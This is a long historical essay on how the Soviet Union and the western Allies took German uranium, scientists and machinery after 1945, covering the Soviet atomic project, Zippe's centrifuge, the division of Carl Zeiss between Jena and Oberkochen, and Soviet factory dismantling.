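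Kurchatov's laboratory had fewer than 100 staff, and close to 40 Soviet atomic scientists went to Germany that spring. The main group reached Berlin on 3 May under Avraamy Zavenyagin, a secret police general who had run mines and smelters with convict labour. The physicists wore the uniforms of secret police colonels. At the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics they found that most of the equipment had gone to southern Germany, but the papers were still there because the deputy director had never received the order to destroy them. The papers gave a full account of the German uranium project, including Werner Heisenberg's formula for the size of a reactor. The formula was of little use because it applied only to simple shapes and Soviet physicists could already calculate harder ones.

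Another group went to Oranienburg, north of Berlin, where the Auer Company had produced uranium for the German project. American bombers had hit the plant heavily, but the group found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide.

Two of the physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, did not know about this find and set off to look for uranium themselves. At a factory in Berlin-Grünau, a young bookkeeper directed them to a building where someone had experimented with uranium. The factory's records showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tons, but the physicists could not tell where. They had the head of the company's Belgian office arrested. He refused to say where the uranium was, so they handed him to military counterintelligence, and by the next morning he had named a town called Neustadt. Germany had about 20 towns with that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone.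 The physicists visited nine before they reached Neustadt am Glewe, where a tannery was storing the uranium in barrels beside the lead it used on hides. They sent more than 100 tons of uranium oxide to Moscow.

Kurchatov wrote in 1946 that the searchers had brought back 300 tons of uranium oxide and other uranium compounds. Oleynikov considers this consistent with the finds at Oranienburg and Neustadt, although the amounts he gives for the two places imply a minimum of only about 200 tons. Even that minimum was almost 30 times what Kurchatov had before.

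### What the western Allies removed

The United States had started looking for German atomic research earlier, in 1943, when General Groves of the Manhattan Project set up an intelligence programme. Its field mission, Alsos, followed the Allied armies through Italy, France and Germany. In November 1944 the mission captured papers in Strasbourg that gave the addresses and telephone numbers of many of the German project's main institutes, according to *Piles of piles* (2020).

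Alsos first had to find out whether Germany was close to a bomb. Once it was clear that Germany was not, keeping German scientists and materials from other countries became more important. Lowenhaupt writes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a history of American efforts to track the Soviet project, that American and British forces seized scientists and materials, including uranium ore, both in their own zones and in the areas promised to France and the Soviet Union. He also counts the bombing of the Auer plant as part of this effort. At Haigerloch in south-western Germany, where Heisenberg's group had built its last experimental reactor, an American team blew up the laboratory just as French troops were entering the town. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, the Americans were also thinking about commercial competition after the war.

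Heisenberg, Otto Hahn and eight other physicists spent about six months at Farm Hall, where the British secretly recorded their conversations. Bernstein writes that the ten had nothing to teach the Allies about nuclear weapons. Lowenhaupt rates the German work more highly and says the physicists were only just short of a chain reaction. Both can be right, because building a reactor is a different task from building a bomb. In June 1942 Heisenberg had told German officials that the country could not build a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale.

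Losing Heisenberg probably did the Soviet atomic project very little harm. The Soviet Union had his institute's papers and learned little from them. It needed uranium and people who knew how to purify it in a factory, and the western Allies failed to stop it from getting either. They bombed the Auer plant but left the oxide, and did not find the company's chief scientist. They were more effective when they took the uranium ore, which Kurchatov could certainly have used.

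### Did the uranium save a year?

The usual estimate is that the German uranium saved the project a year. It comes from Khariton, who recalled that Kurchatov thought so. The estimate is second-hand, and Khariton had found much of the uranium himself, but the dates fit it fairly well.

Kurchatov's first reactor, F-1, started in Moscow on 25 December 1946 with 46 tons of uranium. The first reactor to produce plutonium for bombs started in the Urals in June 1948 with 150 tons. Uranium oxide is about 85 percent uranium by weight, so 300 tons of it could have supplied both reactors with some left over. The plant that made the fuel, at Elektrostal near Moscow, was still using captured German uranium when F-1 started. It opened a workshop for rich imported ores only in the first half of 1947, and another plant began processing poorer Soviet ores that year. Without the German stocks, F-1 would probably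 have had to wait for these ores until about late 1947.

It is harder to say how much later the production reactor would have started, because that depends on how fast the new mines could have grown. British intelligence learned in 1946 that a ten-ton wagon of ore was travelling from Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia to Elektrostal every ten days, or about 365 tons a year, only a fraction of which was uranium.

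Oleynikov estimates that German resources of all kinds saved the Soviet Union up to five years. He seems to get this number by comparing the date of the first Soviet test, August 1949, with an American estimate that the Soviet Union would need ten years. But the American analysts could have been wrong for many reasons, so their mistake is weak evidence of what Germany contributed. A delay of several years is easier to believe if the Soviet Union had also gone without the mines of Saxony and Czechoslovakia, which supplied far more uranium than Soviet mines did. It got that uranium by controlling the territory, though, rather than by capturing existing stocks.

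### Riehl's uranium metal

Nikolaus Riehl, the Auer Company's chief scientist, had moved to a village west of Berlin, hoping that British or American troops would get there first. In mid-May 1945 two Soviet physicists in colonels' uniforms, Lev Artsimovich and Georgy Flerov, came there and asked him to join them in Berlin for a few days, but he did not return home for ten years. Riehl came from St Petersburg and spoke fluent Russian, and Zavenyagin's team valued him so highly that it flew his whole group to Moscow. Like most of the atomic scientists, Riehl was in the Soviet Union more than a year before the mass deportation of October 1946.

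His group set up production in an old munitions factory at Elektrostal. The group had only 14 German specialists, and all its first equipment came from Germany. When a large vacuum furnace went missing, Zavenyagin discovered that it had gone to Siberia by mistake and sent a cargo plane to fetch it.

The group began with the Auer Company's process, which purified uranium by repeated crystallisation, used calcium to turn the oxide into metal, and then melted and cast the metal in a vacuum. Within about two years the plant had changed every step. For purification it switched to ether, which dissolves uranium nitrate and leaves most impurities behind. Riehl had read about this in a Russian translation of the US government's official report on the atomic bomb. His colleagues Günther Wirths and Herbert Thieme quickly worked out how to do it and bought the ceramic equipment from a factory in Thuringia.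 The process was ready by June 1946.

The other two improvements came from the Soviet side. A scientist from a Moscow institute suggested making the metal from uranium tetrafluoride instead of oxide. Riehl suspected that the idea came from spies, though according to some Russian accounts a Soviet laboratory had tried it in 1944. A Soviet factory also supplied a much better vacuum furnace than the German one. Riehl's team was thus valuable more for its ability to make each new method work on a factory scale than for any secret process.

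In November 1946, a month before the F-1 reactor started, the boron in the uranium rose to nearly 100 times the permitted level. Riehl remembered that the Auer Company had kept the oxide in a shed that had once held boric acid, and that Soviet officers had scraped up the oxide along with dirt from the floor. Few people in the Soviet Union would have known about the shed, but the more likely cause was a bad batch of graphite from a Moscow factory.

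Calcium was also in short supply. The Soviet Union had no plant to make the metal, so aircraft carried it from Bitterfeld in the Soviet zone, and Soviet production did not meet the demand until 1950. British intelligence learned that Bitterfeld had orders to make 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, enough for 60 tons of uranium. The CIA then obtained a shipping document for three wagonloads to Elektrostal and, according to Lowenhaupt, concluded that the Soviet Union was at least trying to build a large reactor.

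After the first Soviet test, Riehl received a Stalin Prize of the first class and the title Hero of Socialist Labour. The only other person at the plant to get the title was its director. By 1950 the plant had nearly 10,000 workers and no longer needed the Germans. The team of 14 had achieved so much because it had the raw material, its own equipment and a government that would supply almost anything it asked for. Soviet chemists had made their first kilogram of uranium metal in 1944 and would probably have learned to make it by the ton without the team, but it would have taken them longer.

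### Enrichment at Sukhumi

Most of the other leading scientists went to two former sanatoriums near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea. Manfred von Ardenne, an inventor who had owned a private laboratory in Berlin, ran Institute A. Gustav Hertz, who had won a Nobel Prize in physics, ran Institute G. By von Ardenne's account, Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief in charge of the atomic project, told him in August 1945 to build a bomb. Von Ardenne realised that he would never get home if he built one, so he offered to work on enrichment instead.

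Von Ardenne later claimed to have decided in 1944 to work for the Soviet Union, and said that a Soviet bomb would help to keep the peace. Mick does not believe that von Ardenne chose the Soviet side freely, because the East German authorities kept a letter in which he had offered his services to the Americans. The physicist Heinz Barwich, who worked under Hertz, said he went because he was 33 and unemployed, with three small children and a fourth on the way.

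The work started slowly. Much of the equipment from the two men's Berlin laboratories went to an institute in Kharkov, which had a higher priority. Hertz threatened to do the physics of 1900 unless he got better equipment, and the supply soon improved. Soviet scientists were already working on enrichment. During the war, Kikoin had tried to repeat Hertz's 1932 separation of neon isotopes by diffusion, and *Employees of the Institute of Metal Physics of the Ural Branch* dates his first work on both diffusion and centrifuges to 1943.

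The Germans' main contribution to diffusion was better barriers. A barrier works only if its pores are small compared with the distance a molecule travels before hitting another. That distance shrinks as the pressure rises, so finer pores let a plant run at higher pressure and process more gas. The first Soviet barriers were flat plates of baked nickel powder. About a tenth of their pores were too large to separate anything, and they worked only at pressures of 20 to 30 millimetres of mercury, around 3 or 4 percent of normal air pressure.

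Peter Thiessen, a physical chemist at Institute A, led a group that made tubular diffusion barriers by coating a fine nickel mesh with nickel powder, baking it and rolling it into tubes. The mesh had 10,000 holes per square centimetre, and its wire came from Germany because Soviet industry could not make wire thin enough. Workers had to spray the powder by hand until 1952, and Zavenyagin mocked the process as a craft. At Institute G, Reinhold Reichmann, a former pharmacist, mixed nickel powder with clove oil and other ingredients, pressed the paste into tubes and baked them. He received a Stalin Prize after his death in 1948. Both types of barrier worked at pressures of up to 50 millimetres of mercury, which could raise a plant's output to two or two and a half times its former level if the compressors could cope. The second Soviet diffusion plant used these barriers.

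The first plant, with 6,200 diffusion machines, opened in the Urals in 1948 and at first produced nothing. Hertz, Barwich and Thiessen joined the specialists who went there that October to find out why. The main problem was corrosion. The gas reacted with moisture and left a powder inside the machines. Thiessen and a Soviet colleague proposed protecting the surfaces with a hot mixture of fluorine and air. Even after the repairs, the plant could enrich uranium to only 75 percent, and Artsimovich's electromagnetic separator had to raise it to the 90 percent needed for a bomb.

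Other German projects did worse. Von Ardenne also worked on electromagnetic separation, but he was still struggling with his machine when Artsimovich's was already running. The chemist Max Volmer helped design a heavy water plant at Norilsk, in the far north, which filled with foam when it started up in 1952 and closed ten years later. Heinz Pose's group at Obninsk studied reactors that used beryllium, and found that it absorbed as many neutrons as it produced.

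None of the enrichment work could have hastened the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium. A bomb with uranium-235 followed in 1951.

### Zippe's centrifuge

The centrifuge had the longest influence of anything the German institutes produced, although few people expected much from it at the time. Wellerstein (2012) describes it in *Zippe's Centrifuges* as more or less abandoned during the war. The American physicist Jesse Beams had separated chlorine isotopes with fast centrifuges in the 1930s, but the machines were unreliable. Fritz Lange, a German émigré in the Soviet Union, had built one in 1940 that weighed nearly a ton.

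Max Steenbeck, a physicist from Siemens, was in a prison camp in Poland when he wrote to the secret police about his scientific background. They sent him to Institute A to work on new ways of separating isotopes. In the summer of 1946 Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, joined him from a prisoner-of-war camp near Moscow. Neither had worked on centrifuges before, but they had Beams's published papers. Steenbeck developed the theory and Zippe ran the experiments, with a group of more than 60 Germans and Russians.

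Steenbeck first imagined a thin-walled tube ten metres long that would enrich uranium to weapons grade in a single step. The group began with a two-metre tube and shortened it to 25 centimetres, with a wall 0.15 millimetres thick. The tube spun on a needle, which caused much less friction than the heavy shaft and bearings of Lange's machine. On 1 March 1948 Steenbeck came back from Moscow with an ultimatum to separate uranium within a month or stop work, and the group succeeded with ten days to spare. Zippe told Bernstein that the best centrifuge they built was an aluminium tube 10 centimetres wide that turned about 67,000 times a minute. Such machines could run for months.

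In 1952 the work moved to a factory in Leningrad. Nikolai Sinev, a Soviet engineer there, later said that the German design, three metres long with nine sections, was impractical and that his own team had made all the remaining improvements. Zippe said that he had spent two more years in Leningrad developing short centrifuges with Soviet colleagues. The final machine was probably a joint product, and it is no longer possible to say exactly who contributed what.

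The Soviet authorities released Zippe in 1956 without letting him take any plans, but, as Bernstein puts it, "he had them in his head". At a conference in 1957 he realised how far ahead of western work the group had been. He applied for a patent, and American scientists raised money to bring him to the University of Virginia, where Beams worked. Between 1958 and 1960 Zippe rebuilt the short centrifuge there, largely from memory. The American government was alarmed at how simple it was and persuaded West Germany to make its centrifuge research secret in 1960.

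Zippe's transfer of the centrifuge to the United States is one of the clearest cases of a person carrying a technology across a border without documents. The machine was small enough for one physicist to know every part of it, and Zippe had spent years building and breaking versions of it. His hosts at the laboratory in Virginia had long experience with fast centrifuges, so they could understand what he told them and make the parts he needed.

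But Zippe left with knowledge of only a working prototype. He believed that the Soviet Union had given up on centrifuges and was surprised to learn in 1990 that it had gone on to make millions of them. Bernstein estimates that one of the simple centrifuges Iran first used would need about 77 years to produce a kilogram of highly enriched uranium, so a country that wants a bomb has to make thousands of reliable copies and connect them. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, includes among the requirements for nuclear weapons an institution that can manage a large construction project, which one person's knowledge cannot replace.

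After returning from the Soviet Union, Zippe advised the German and Dutch centrifuge programmes. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands combined their work in 1970 and created Urenco, which still enriches uranium with centrifuges. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan got access to the designs through a job in the Netherlands. He took plans home and later supplied the technology to Iran and North Korea. The National Security Archive notes that an understanding to keep centrifuges secret had existed since 1960 but did not prevent the theft.

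### Espionage and Soviet physics

The Soviet bomb itself owed more to spies in the United States than to Germans. In late 1942 Kurchatov read more than 200 intelligence reports on the American and British work. Soviet agents later supplied details of the bomb design and drawings of the American diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. Because the bomb followed American plans, Oleynikov calls it an "American bomb" and says it could never have been a German one. Intelligence also affected what the Germans worked on. Soviet scientists had favoured centrifuges around 1940 but turned to diffusion after learning that the Americans were using it. This may help explain why Steenbeck struggled to keep his centrifuge project going.

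The stolen information was useful only to people who could check it and build from it. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, the intelligence reports led the Soviet government to draw on scientific expertise built up over the previous two decades. Kurchatov's staff designed and built the F-1 reactor. Spies could tell them how much uranium a reactor needed, but neither espionage nor Soviet physics could supply it, so German stocks filled the gap.

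German equipment helped the project in smaller ways. Before 1945 Kurchatov's researchers had to borrow even a simple electrical meter from another laboratory for a day or two. Captured instruments let them begin full-scale experiments, and German calculating machines replaced their slide rules. Most of the electronic components in the instruments for the 1949 test were captured, and the control board at the test site had 200 relays from a V-2 factory.

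## Carl Zeiss Jena: staff taken west, machinery taken east

Carl Zeiss, the optical company at Jena in Thuringia, comes closest to allowing a direct comparison between captured people and captured machines. In June 1945 the US Army took its managers and leading scientists west, and from October 1946 the Soviet Union shipped nearly all its machinery east. Most of the workforce stayed in Jena. Its successors were a new company at Oberkochen in the American zone, several enlarged factories in the Soviet Union, and a rebuilt works at Jena.

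The comparison is a poor way to separate the effects of staff and machinery, because the people who went west obtained some Zeiss machines and Zeiss staff also went east with the machinery.

### Lenses, glass and measurement

Zeiss made microscopes, camera lenses, surveying instruments and gauges that other factories used to check their work. During the war it also made rangefinders and bombsights. Its neighbour Schott made the glass. The Carl Zeiss Foundation owned the optical works and a controlling share of Schott. Allied inspectors reached Jena in late May 1945, and CIOS's *Report on the Firm of Carl Zeiss, Jena* records that they counted 12,251 machines.

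Glass bends blue light more than red, so a single lens produces coloured fringes. Designers cancel most of this error by combining lenses made from different types of glass. At first, Carl Zeiss built his compound microscopes by trial and error. He disliked this method, according to ABDO's *Zeiss Company History* (2019), and in the late 1860s he persuaded the physicist Ernst Abbe to look for a scientific one. Abbe's calculations let Zeiss specify every lens in advance, but only if the glass had exactly the properties the calculations assumed. The chemist Otto Schott came to Jena in the 1880s to make such glass.

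Much of the work still depended on skill. A glassmaker had to melt, stir and slowly cool each batch without leaving streaks, and two batches from the same recipe could differ slightly. A polisher had to shape the lens to within a fraction of a wavelength of light, well under a thousandth of a millimetre. To check the shape, the polisher laid the lens on a master glass, looked at the coloured rings that light formed in the gap, and judged where to rub a little more. A factory cannot make a surface more accurately than it can measure it, so the testing instruments mattered as much as the grinding machines. A victor who wanted to make Zeiss lenses needed the calculations, the right glass, the instruments and the workers.

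### The evacuation to Heidenheim

On 24 and 25 June 1945, a week before American troops left Thuringia, columns of army trucks took away 126 men of Zeiss and Schott with their families. These figures come from a company history that the camera dealer Pacific Rim Camera has put online. Becker's *Sie sind unser Schicksal*, a history of the Oberkochen works, makes clear that the usual figure of 84 covers Zeiss alone. Those 84 included top managers, scientists, designers and technicians. The two figures agree if the other 42 men came from Schott. Hagmann's count of 400 scientists covers all of Jena, so it probably includes staff of the university and other institutes.

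The Americans wanted to keep the people they had taken west from the Soviet Union, but had little work for them. According to Hagmann's *Push & Pull* (2022), many of the scientists waited in Heidenheim for about three years, and only a few received offers from the United States. The Zeiss group nearly broke up because other companies were hiring its members and some wanted to go back to Jena.

Werner Kliefoth, the mayor who thought that Germany could rebuild its factories but not replace its lost scientists, was one of the evacuees. His original wording was a little more cautious. He told a physics conference that "dismantled" physicists' brains could not be replaced *ohne weiteres* ("just like that"). He was speaking to physicists about their own value, but his prediction could be tested in Jena, which had lost both its leading scientists and its machines.

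### The dismantling

For more than a year the Soviet authorities left the Jena works in place and took its products. In September 1946 its directors told the Associated Press, with four Russian officers in the room, that the Soviets had taken goods worth about £6 million (Evening Star, *Zeiss Optical Products*, 1946). In October the Soviets began the main dismantling and deported some of the remaining specialists in Operation Osoaviakhim.

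The CIA's *Re-establishment of the Zeise Works* (1947) estimates that the Soviets removed over 90 percent of the plant. Zeiss Historica's article *After Dresden*, which camera historian Larry Gubas based on the company's archive in Jena, puts the loss at 98 percent of the production equipment. Even at the lower figure, the Soviets would have taken some 11,000 of the machines that Allied inspectors had counted.

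The CIA's *Research and Development at Carl Zeiss, Jena* (1953) reports that the dismantling also destroyed the scientific data and construction drawings still at Jena. This was perhaps as serious as the loss of the machines, because Zeiss designed its products by calculation.

### The new company at Oberkochen

In February 1946 the American military government let the Zeiss group in Heidenheim open an optical repair shop, and in June it allowed manufacturing. The group rented an empty factory in nearby Oberkochen and started with about 200 people, including newly hired opticians and mechanics and former Zeiss workers returning from prisoner-of-war camps.

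Most of the first machines at Oberkochen came from workshops that Zeiss had set up during the war in the prisons at Amberg and Ebrach in Bavaria. The Zeiss Foundation, based in the Soviet zone, contributed these machines, valued at 500,000 marks, and 450,000 marks in cash. Together these made up nearly all of the new western company's capital of one million marks. Becker notes that the founders needed Jena's consent. The company was formally established in October 1946, the month in which the Soviets began to strip Jena.

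The Americans had also moved important company documents to Heidenheim, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Carl Zeiss opens a workshop*. An article in Neue Justiz (1954), an East German legal journal, adds machines, patents and drawings, though it also accuses the American army of working with German fascists. *Präzision als Leitbild?* (Schramm, 2005), a comparison of the two companies, finds that the papers on microscopes had too many gaps for the designers at Oberkochen to continue Jena's work, so they recalculated the lenses. Replacing the missing material took several years, and Oberkochen introduced its first new microscope range, the Standard, in 1950.

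Oberkochen's workforce grew to 750 by June 1948, 1,400 by November 1949 and 2,300 by March 1951. About a third of the 1949 workforce, roughly 470 people, came from Jena, more than five times the 84 from Zeiss on the army trucks. Refugees from the Jena works had begun to arrive in January 1947, and the company housed them in emergency quarters on the factory site. By 1951 another 42 percent of the staff were Germans expelled from their homes further east, mainly from Czechoslovakia, and the company had sought out skilled workers among them. It also trained mechanics and, from 1948, lens makers, but it had only 60 apprentices in 1951.

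The 84 evacuees supplied the management and the leading designers for the refounded Zeiss at Oberkochen, and they gave the refugees somewhere to go. They usually get the credit for refounding the firm, but they could not have staffed a factory, and most of the skilled workers came later and by their own choice. Oberkochen is better evidence for the value of a large skilled workforce than of an evacuated elite.

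Schott's evacuees also founded a new company in the west, which opened its main works at Mainz in 1952.

### Krasnogorsk and Leningrad

Much of the Jena equipment went to a state optical works at Krasnogorsk, near Moscow. This plant had sent its own optical equipment to Novosibirsk during the war and got only a small part of it back. The CIA's *Production at Zavod 393 at Krasnogorsk* (1953) gives the account of a German specialist who worked there until January 1952. In 1946 and 1947 the Soviets refitted the plant almost entirely with machines from Jena, and nearly all the measuring and testing instruments also came from Zeiss. German specialists installed the machines and trained the Soviet staff.

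The plant learned to make Zeiss products in stages. It began in 1947 with rectifiers, which correct the tilt in aerial photographs so that mapmakers can use them. The first 15 to 20 used parts that the Soviets had ordered from Jena before the dismantling. The plant then made the parts itself without changing the design, and by the end of 1951 it had built about 50. It did the same with the stereocomparator, an instrument for measuring pairs of photographs. As with the V-2, the Soviets wanted an exact copy first, and the plant never produced the version with a more powerful optical system that the Germans designed.

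The Krasnogorsk plant had the machines and the trainers, but its supply of optical glass was unreliable. The Soviet catalogue offered as many types as Schott's, but after a designer chose one, the plant would receive a different type, or glass that bent light by a slightly different amount, and the designer had to recalculate the lens. Brass and aluminium were also scarce, and the plant had to make some of its own electric motors. A workshop in Jena could rely on its neighbour to deliver the glass it had ordered, and the Soviets could not move that relationship east with the machinery.

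The Soviet Union had able optical designers of its own, however. For one mapping camera, the Germans at Krasnogorsk used a Soviet lens, the Russar, which covered an unusually wide angle of 122 degrees. The best evidence that Krasnogorsk could do more than copy is a new aerial camera that Soviet engineers developed without German help. In 1950 it replaced the captured German cameras that the plant had been repairing for the air force. In 1949 an employee of the State Optical Institute in Leningrad won a Stalin Prize for a map projector. The Germans believed that the design came from their drawings, begun in Jena in 1946, but they had an obvious interest in claiming credit.

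From March 1949 the Krasnogorsk authorities restricted the Germans' movements so tightly that they no longer knew everything the plant made. Nearly all the Jena specialists eventually went home. The CIA's *German and Soviet Personnel at Zavod 393, Krasnogorsk* (1954) reports that Soviet engineers then took over most of their design work, and estimates that the plant had 4,000 employees.

Other equipment and people went to Leningrad. Gubas found records showing that the Soviets moved Zeiss's microscope production to a works there that still makes microscopes under the name LOMO. Jena specialists spent about six years at the Progress Works, an optical development factory near the city, according to a CIA report (1952).

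### From Contax to Kiev

The best-documented transfer is of the Contax, a 35-millimetre camera with a built-in rangefinder. Zeiss Ikon, a subsidiary of Zeiss, had made it in Dresden until bombing wrecked the production line. According to Leitz Auction, the Soviets first tried to move the Dresden line to Kiev in 1945 and failed.

The Soviets then had Zeiss in Jena build a new camera production line. By November 1945 they had asked for eight complete sets of drawings, samples of the camera and its lenses, instruction for Soviet workers, and a line that could make 5,000 cameras a month. Zeiss set up the line at Saalfeld, south of Jena. A plan from February 1946 called for Zeiss to make about 3,700 cameras between September 1946 and March 1947, so that the Germans would get the line working before it was packed up.

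In 1947 the equipment moved to the Arsenal factory in Kiev, along with a stock of finished parts. Zeiss technicians had gone there with the October deportation, and the CIA's *Zeiss, Jena, Personnel Transferred to Arsenal No. 1, Kiev* (1953) lists some who came back in January 1952. The factory produced its first cameras in the same year that the equipment arrived, under the name Kiev. Some of the early ones still have the word Contax on the back of the front plate. Gubas dismisses the familiar stories of machinery rusting in railway yards, at least for this camera. (He later published some corrections to the article.)

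Zeiss Ikon's staff in Stuttgart also wanted to make the Contax again. They had no drawings, no production line and no experience with 35-millimetre cameras, and they lost the designer Hubert Nerwin to the United States in 1947. Their new Contax came out in 1951, four years after the Soviet Kiev. If the report of the 1945 failure is right, the Soviets succeeded on their second attempt, after Germans had redrawn the camera, rebuilt the production line, run it and gone with it to teach.

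The Stuttgart camera was better, with an improved version of the old metal shutter. Arsenal kept making the Kiev into the 1980s with only modest changes to a basically 1930s design. The transfer quickly gave the Soviet Union a good camera, but Arsenal improved it much less than Soviet engineers improved captured engines.

### Jena without its machines

In April 1947, about six months after the main dismantling began, the Soviet military administration ordered the Germans to rebuild the Jena works. It had the Thuringian government lend tens of millions of marks without interest. That summer it also provided machines, mostly from the equipment it had dismantled, but much of this equipment was too damaged to use. Zeiss companies in the western zones also sent some machinery.

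The workforce recovered much faster than the equipment. By the end of August 1947, the department that made aerial cameras had 5,500 workers, compared with 6,000 during the war. It is less clear how much they could produce in a half-empty factory. The works became state property in July 1948, which the workforce bitterly resisted, according to the Zeiss archive.

From 1946 to 1952 the staff at Jena worked mainly to get the firm back to where it had been in 1945. Designers redrew the products and designed a new set of test equipment. They did little original research, partly because many of the leading scientists were in the Soviet Union. The Soviet authorities also made the designers work on products Zeiss did not normally make, such as a trainer for air gunners. The laboratory that grew crystals for infrared instruments needed large platinum crucibles, which its former suppliers no longer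 made, so it worked with one faulty crucible until a replacement came in June 1952.

By the end of 1952 Jena had largely made up the loss, although it was still borrowing some test equipment from technical institutes. It was making new electron microscopes, polarising microscopes and camera lenses. Paul Görlich, who had run the photocell laboratory at Krasnogorsk, returned from the Soviet Union and took over research at Jena in the summer of 1952.

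The Jena works lost nearly all its machines, its drawings, its top managers and many of its best scientists, but regained its former technical level in about six years. Oberkochen needed five years from the evacuation to bring out a new microscope range. Kliefoth was right that a factory could replace its machines, but Jena also replaced much of its lost leadership, because thousands of trained workers and engineers had stayed.

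### How fair is the comparison?

By the 1980s Oberkochen was ahead of Jena in several fields, but the two companies worked in such different countries that the lead is weak evidence of how valuable the 84 staff evacuated in 1945 were.

West Germany received Marshall aid, but East Germany did not. The aid began to arrive only in 1948, when Oberkochen already had several hundred employees, so it cannot explain how the company started, though it may well have helped the company grow later by reviving its customers' businesses. State support also helped Oberkochen provide 1,175 flats for its staff by the end of 1954. West Germany had three to four times as many people as East Germany (Stokes, *Constructing Socialism*, 2000), and Oberkochen still sold more in this larger home market than abroad in the early 1960s.

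The Zeiss name was valuable too. In 1952 the two companies tacitly agreed to share a sales organisation in the west and to make complementary products. The arrangement collapsed after an East German state trading agency took over Jena's sales, and in February 1954 Oberkochen forbade the agency to use the Zeiss name. The companies fought over the name in court for years, so Jena's western sales are a poor measure of how good its instruments were.

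Central planning probably did the most damage. Schramm finds that Jena was still innovating in the 1960s. Its laser microanalyser of 1965, which vaporised a tiny spot on a sample to find out what it was made of, followed an American device but had better microscope optics. Around 1970 Jena turned to imitation. It began research on laser scanning microscopes in 1975 and then dropped it, supposedly for lack of staff. Oberkochen started four years later and had one in production by 1984. Jena employed at least 10,000 people in research and development by the late 1980s. Its director, Wolfgang Biermann, admitted in 1983 that it produced too few original ideas, but added that "where we follow a development, we are quite good".

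Schramm attributes the change to an inflexible planning system that gave managers little reward for taking risks, and to the retirement of older leaders, including Görlich. If the loss of people in 1945 had been decisive, the gap should have been widest in the 1950s and narrowed as Jena trained replacements.

The evacuation may still have had some lasting effect. As early as 1953 Jena was basing new spectrometers on American models by Perkin-Elmer and Bausch & Lomb, which suggests that it was short of original designers well before 1970. In 1971 its researchers complained that Zeiss's typical skill in precision work was partly disappearing, even among skilled workers. But Jena remained competitive in conventional optics until 1990. Its 1982 microscope range had a colour-corrected optical system that Oberkochen matched only in 1986, though Oberkochen had better coatings and better automatic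 image analysis.

After German reunification, the western company took over Jena's traditional optical business in 1991, with about 2,800 employees.

### Optics for chipmaking

Oberkochen is now the headquarters of Carl Zeiss SMT, which supplies the optics for the most advanced chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML builds these machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Glass and air absorb this light, so the machines use curved mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses. Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's only supplier of these mirrors, which have dozens of extremely thin layers of molybdenum and silicon and must have surfaces accurate to a small fraction of a nanometre.

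The evacuation has a real but distant link to the mirrors Zeiss makes for ASML. Nearly all the people on the trucks had retired by the time ASML was founded in 1984, and the decisive work on the mirrors came later still. Jena had developed its own lithography equipment from the late 1960s, so the evacuation had not given Oberkochen a skill that Jena lacked. Oberkochen's advantages were four decades of unbroken practice and customers who kept asking for greater precision and could pay for it. As with lenses, Zeiss could polish the mirrors only as accurately as it could measure them, so it first had to develop special measuring machines.

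## Soviet dismantling of factories in the eastern zone

The Zeiss works at Jena was one of about 3,400 sites that the Soviet Union dismantled in its zone of Germany and in Berlin between 1945 and 1948. The removals took roughly a third of the zone's industrial capacity. Some of the machinery was making lorries within about two years, while some was still lying in sandy sheds in 1951. This difference depended partly on the condition of the machines when they left Germany, and at least as much on whether the receiving factory had a roof, electricity and people who could run them.

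### Rival ministries and trophy brigades

On 25 February 1945 Stalin created a Special Committee under Georgy Malenkov, one of his closest deputies, to run the removals. The army's trophy brigades, units that gathered captured property, carried out much of the work. By September there were 48 of them, including 23 in Germany, according to RussianSpaceWeb. In March the government also made the construction ministry responsible for dismantling factories. The ministry received hundreds of engineers and skilled workers, 10,000 men in dismantling and labour battalions, and 650 extra lorries and tractors, according to *Рэпарацыі з Германіі ў Беларусь у 1945–1948 гг* (Barabash, 2015), a study of reparations to Belarus.

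The industrial ministries competed for the plants. *Репарационные изъятия металлургического оборудования в странах Центральной и Восточной Европы* (Zapariy, Zapariy and Melnikov, 2023) describes a dispute in spring 1945 over two cement works in Upper Silesia, in what is now Poland. The ministry for non-ferrous metals wanted their equipment to make alumina, the raw material for aluminium. The building-materials ministry wanted one of the works to make cement for Soviet reconstruction. Marshal Zhukov objected to dismantling the other because it was still running and employed 1,030 people, but the metals ministry got both.

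Zhukov's objection was typical of the officers who governed the occupied areas, because they needed working factories and the commissions from Moscow had come to take the machines. *Russian Policy*, a London news report from September 1945 available on Papers Past, describes commissions removing machinery despite local Soviet administrators' efforts to stop them. Quarrels over resources in the zone could be violent. Cambridge University Press's summary of a history by Filip Slaveski mentions street shootouts between the army and the Soviet military administration.

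The CIA's *Industrial Dismantling in the Russian Zone* (1950) divides the removals into three waves. The first began in late April 1945, before the fighting had ended. It was the most chaotic, because the Soviet leaders feared a conflict with the western powers and wanted to act before the Allies agreed on reparations. The second followed an order of March 1946, which listed 215 plants. The third began immediately after the Berlin elections of 20 October 1946, at the same time as Operation Osoaviakhim. It took Zeiss as well as plants where Germans had been developing weapons for the Soviets, such as Junkers at Dessau. In the later waves the Soviets often deported the managers, engineers and skilled workers they needed before shipping the machinery.

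### Taking a factory apart

Edwin Pauley and his adviser Luther Gulick saw the results of the first wave of dismantling in Berlin on 26 July 1945. The Soviets had held the whole city until western troops arrived early that month. *The Representative on the Allied Commission on Reparations (Pauley) to the Secretary* (Pauley, 1945) covers five factories in the American sector. One, which made artificial silk and wool from wood pulp, had lost 80 percent of its machinery, including two steam turbines and the pumps from seven wells. The removal crews had also taken all its specifications and process records, along with four technicians. At a Zeiss Ikon factory, 95 percent of the machine tools were gone, some 1,800 in all.

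Gulick's notes describe a more methodical operation than Pauley's phrase "organized vandalism" suggests. The crews numbered the machines and addressed them to places chosen in advance, apparently so that workers there could set them up in the same layout. They also tried to persuade many more technicians to go, which suggests they knew they would need technicians for the machinery. But the factory superintendents reported that precision and measuring machines had stood unprotected along the streets, and the crews left some equipment behind because they had no transport for it.

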